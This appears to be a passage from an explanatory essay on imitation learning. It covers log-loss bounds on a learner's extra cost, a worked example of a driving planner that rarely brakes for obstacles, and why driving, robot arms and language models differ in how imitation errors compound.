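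A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Add up the log loss over each whole demonstration, and let $L$ be the average total. The learner then reproduces the expert's entire sequence of actions with a probability of at least $e^{-L}$. If no task can cost more than $C$, the learner's extra cost is at most

$$C\,(1-e^{-L})\le C L$$

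Task length does not appear in this limit. $L$ can still grow with length, but it doesn't have to, because a longer demonstration also gives the learner more examples of the same rules.

This argument requires a consistent expert, a learner that receives the information the expert acts on, and a cap on the total cost. Driving meets these conditions only partly. A crash ends the drive, which caps the cost, and the planners in Waymo's scaling study assign a probability to each movement on a fixed list, so log loss applies to them directly. But human drivers are not consistent, as in the example of the delivery van, and planners trained to minimise distance in metres do not use log loss.

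Even when the conditions hold, the limit applies only to the average over all drives. Suppose an obstacle appears in 5 of 1,000 drives, and the planner gives braking a probability of 1% in those five and drives exactly like the expert in the rest. Then $L=0.005\times\ln 100$, or 0.023, so the planner can crash in at most 2.3% of drives. It hits 99% of the obstacles, but because obstacles are rare, it crashes in only about 0.5% of drives, which is well within the limit.

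*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that errors grow exponentially with continuous actions when both the learner and the expert respond smoothly to small changes and always give the same output for the same situation. The result applies to any method that learns only from expert data, including reinforcement learning on recordings. There are exceptions when the expert data is varied, or when the learner reacts abruptly, bases its actions on more than the current situation, or acts with a randomness that depends strongly on the situation.

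A planner that always outputs one averaged path resembles the learners in this theorem. The theorem may not apply to planners that choose from a list of paths, generate paths by diffusion, or use past motion, although using past motion brings the copycat problem. ChauffeurNet's altered paths are a way to add the missing variety.

*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) shows that, for continuous actions, a learner's trajectories approximate the expert's if low-level controllers keep the system near its intended path and training adds suitable noise to the data. Cars have such controllers, so driving partly meets these conditions. But a controller that accurately follows a planned path will hit a parked car if the path runs through one.

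Staying near the expert's path helps more when the cost changes slowly with position. If moving one metre away adds at most $K$ to the cost, then a path within $d$ metres of the expert's path has a cost at most $Kd$ higher. Beside a parked car, one more centimetre can turn a safe pass into a collision, so no value of $K$ gives a useful bound.

### What makes driving prone to the failure

Imitation is riskier in driving because some decisive cues are rare, harm jumps at contact, and successive actions are strongly correlated. Robot arms share more of these features than language models do.

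Obstacles are rare in driving recordings, whereas almost every demonstration of a grasping task includes the grasp. The grasp may be so brief that an average hides errors in it, but the network trains on many examples, and researchers can find grasps in ordinary test data. In language, whether an answer is right can depend on a few words, and many facts appear only rarely in the training text.

Small errors can cause large failures in robot arms too. In Kripner and Straka's chess task, a grasp a few millimetres off centre topples the king. But an arm that misses an object can often open its gripper and try again, while a car cannot undo a collision. One wrong digit can also spoil a language model's answer, though many different wordings are equally good, and a model that writes out its reasoning may correct a mistake before it answers.

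A robot arm's commands, like a driver's, usually change little between camera frames, so continuing the current motion is a good prediction in both fields. A language model gains little from the same shortcut, because repeating the previous word is almost always wrong. But every word it writes becomes part of its next input, so one mistake can still lead to more.
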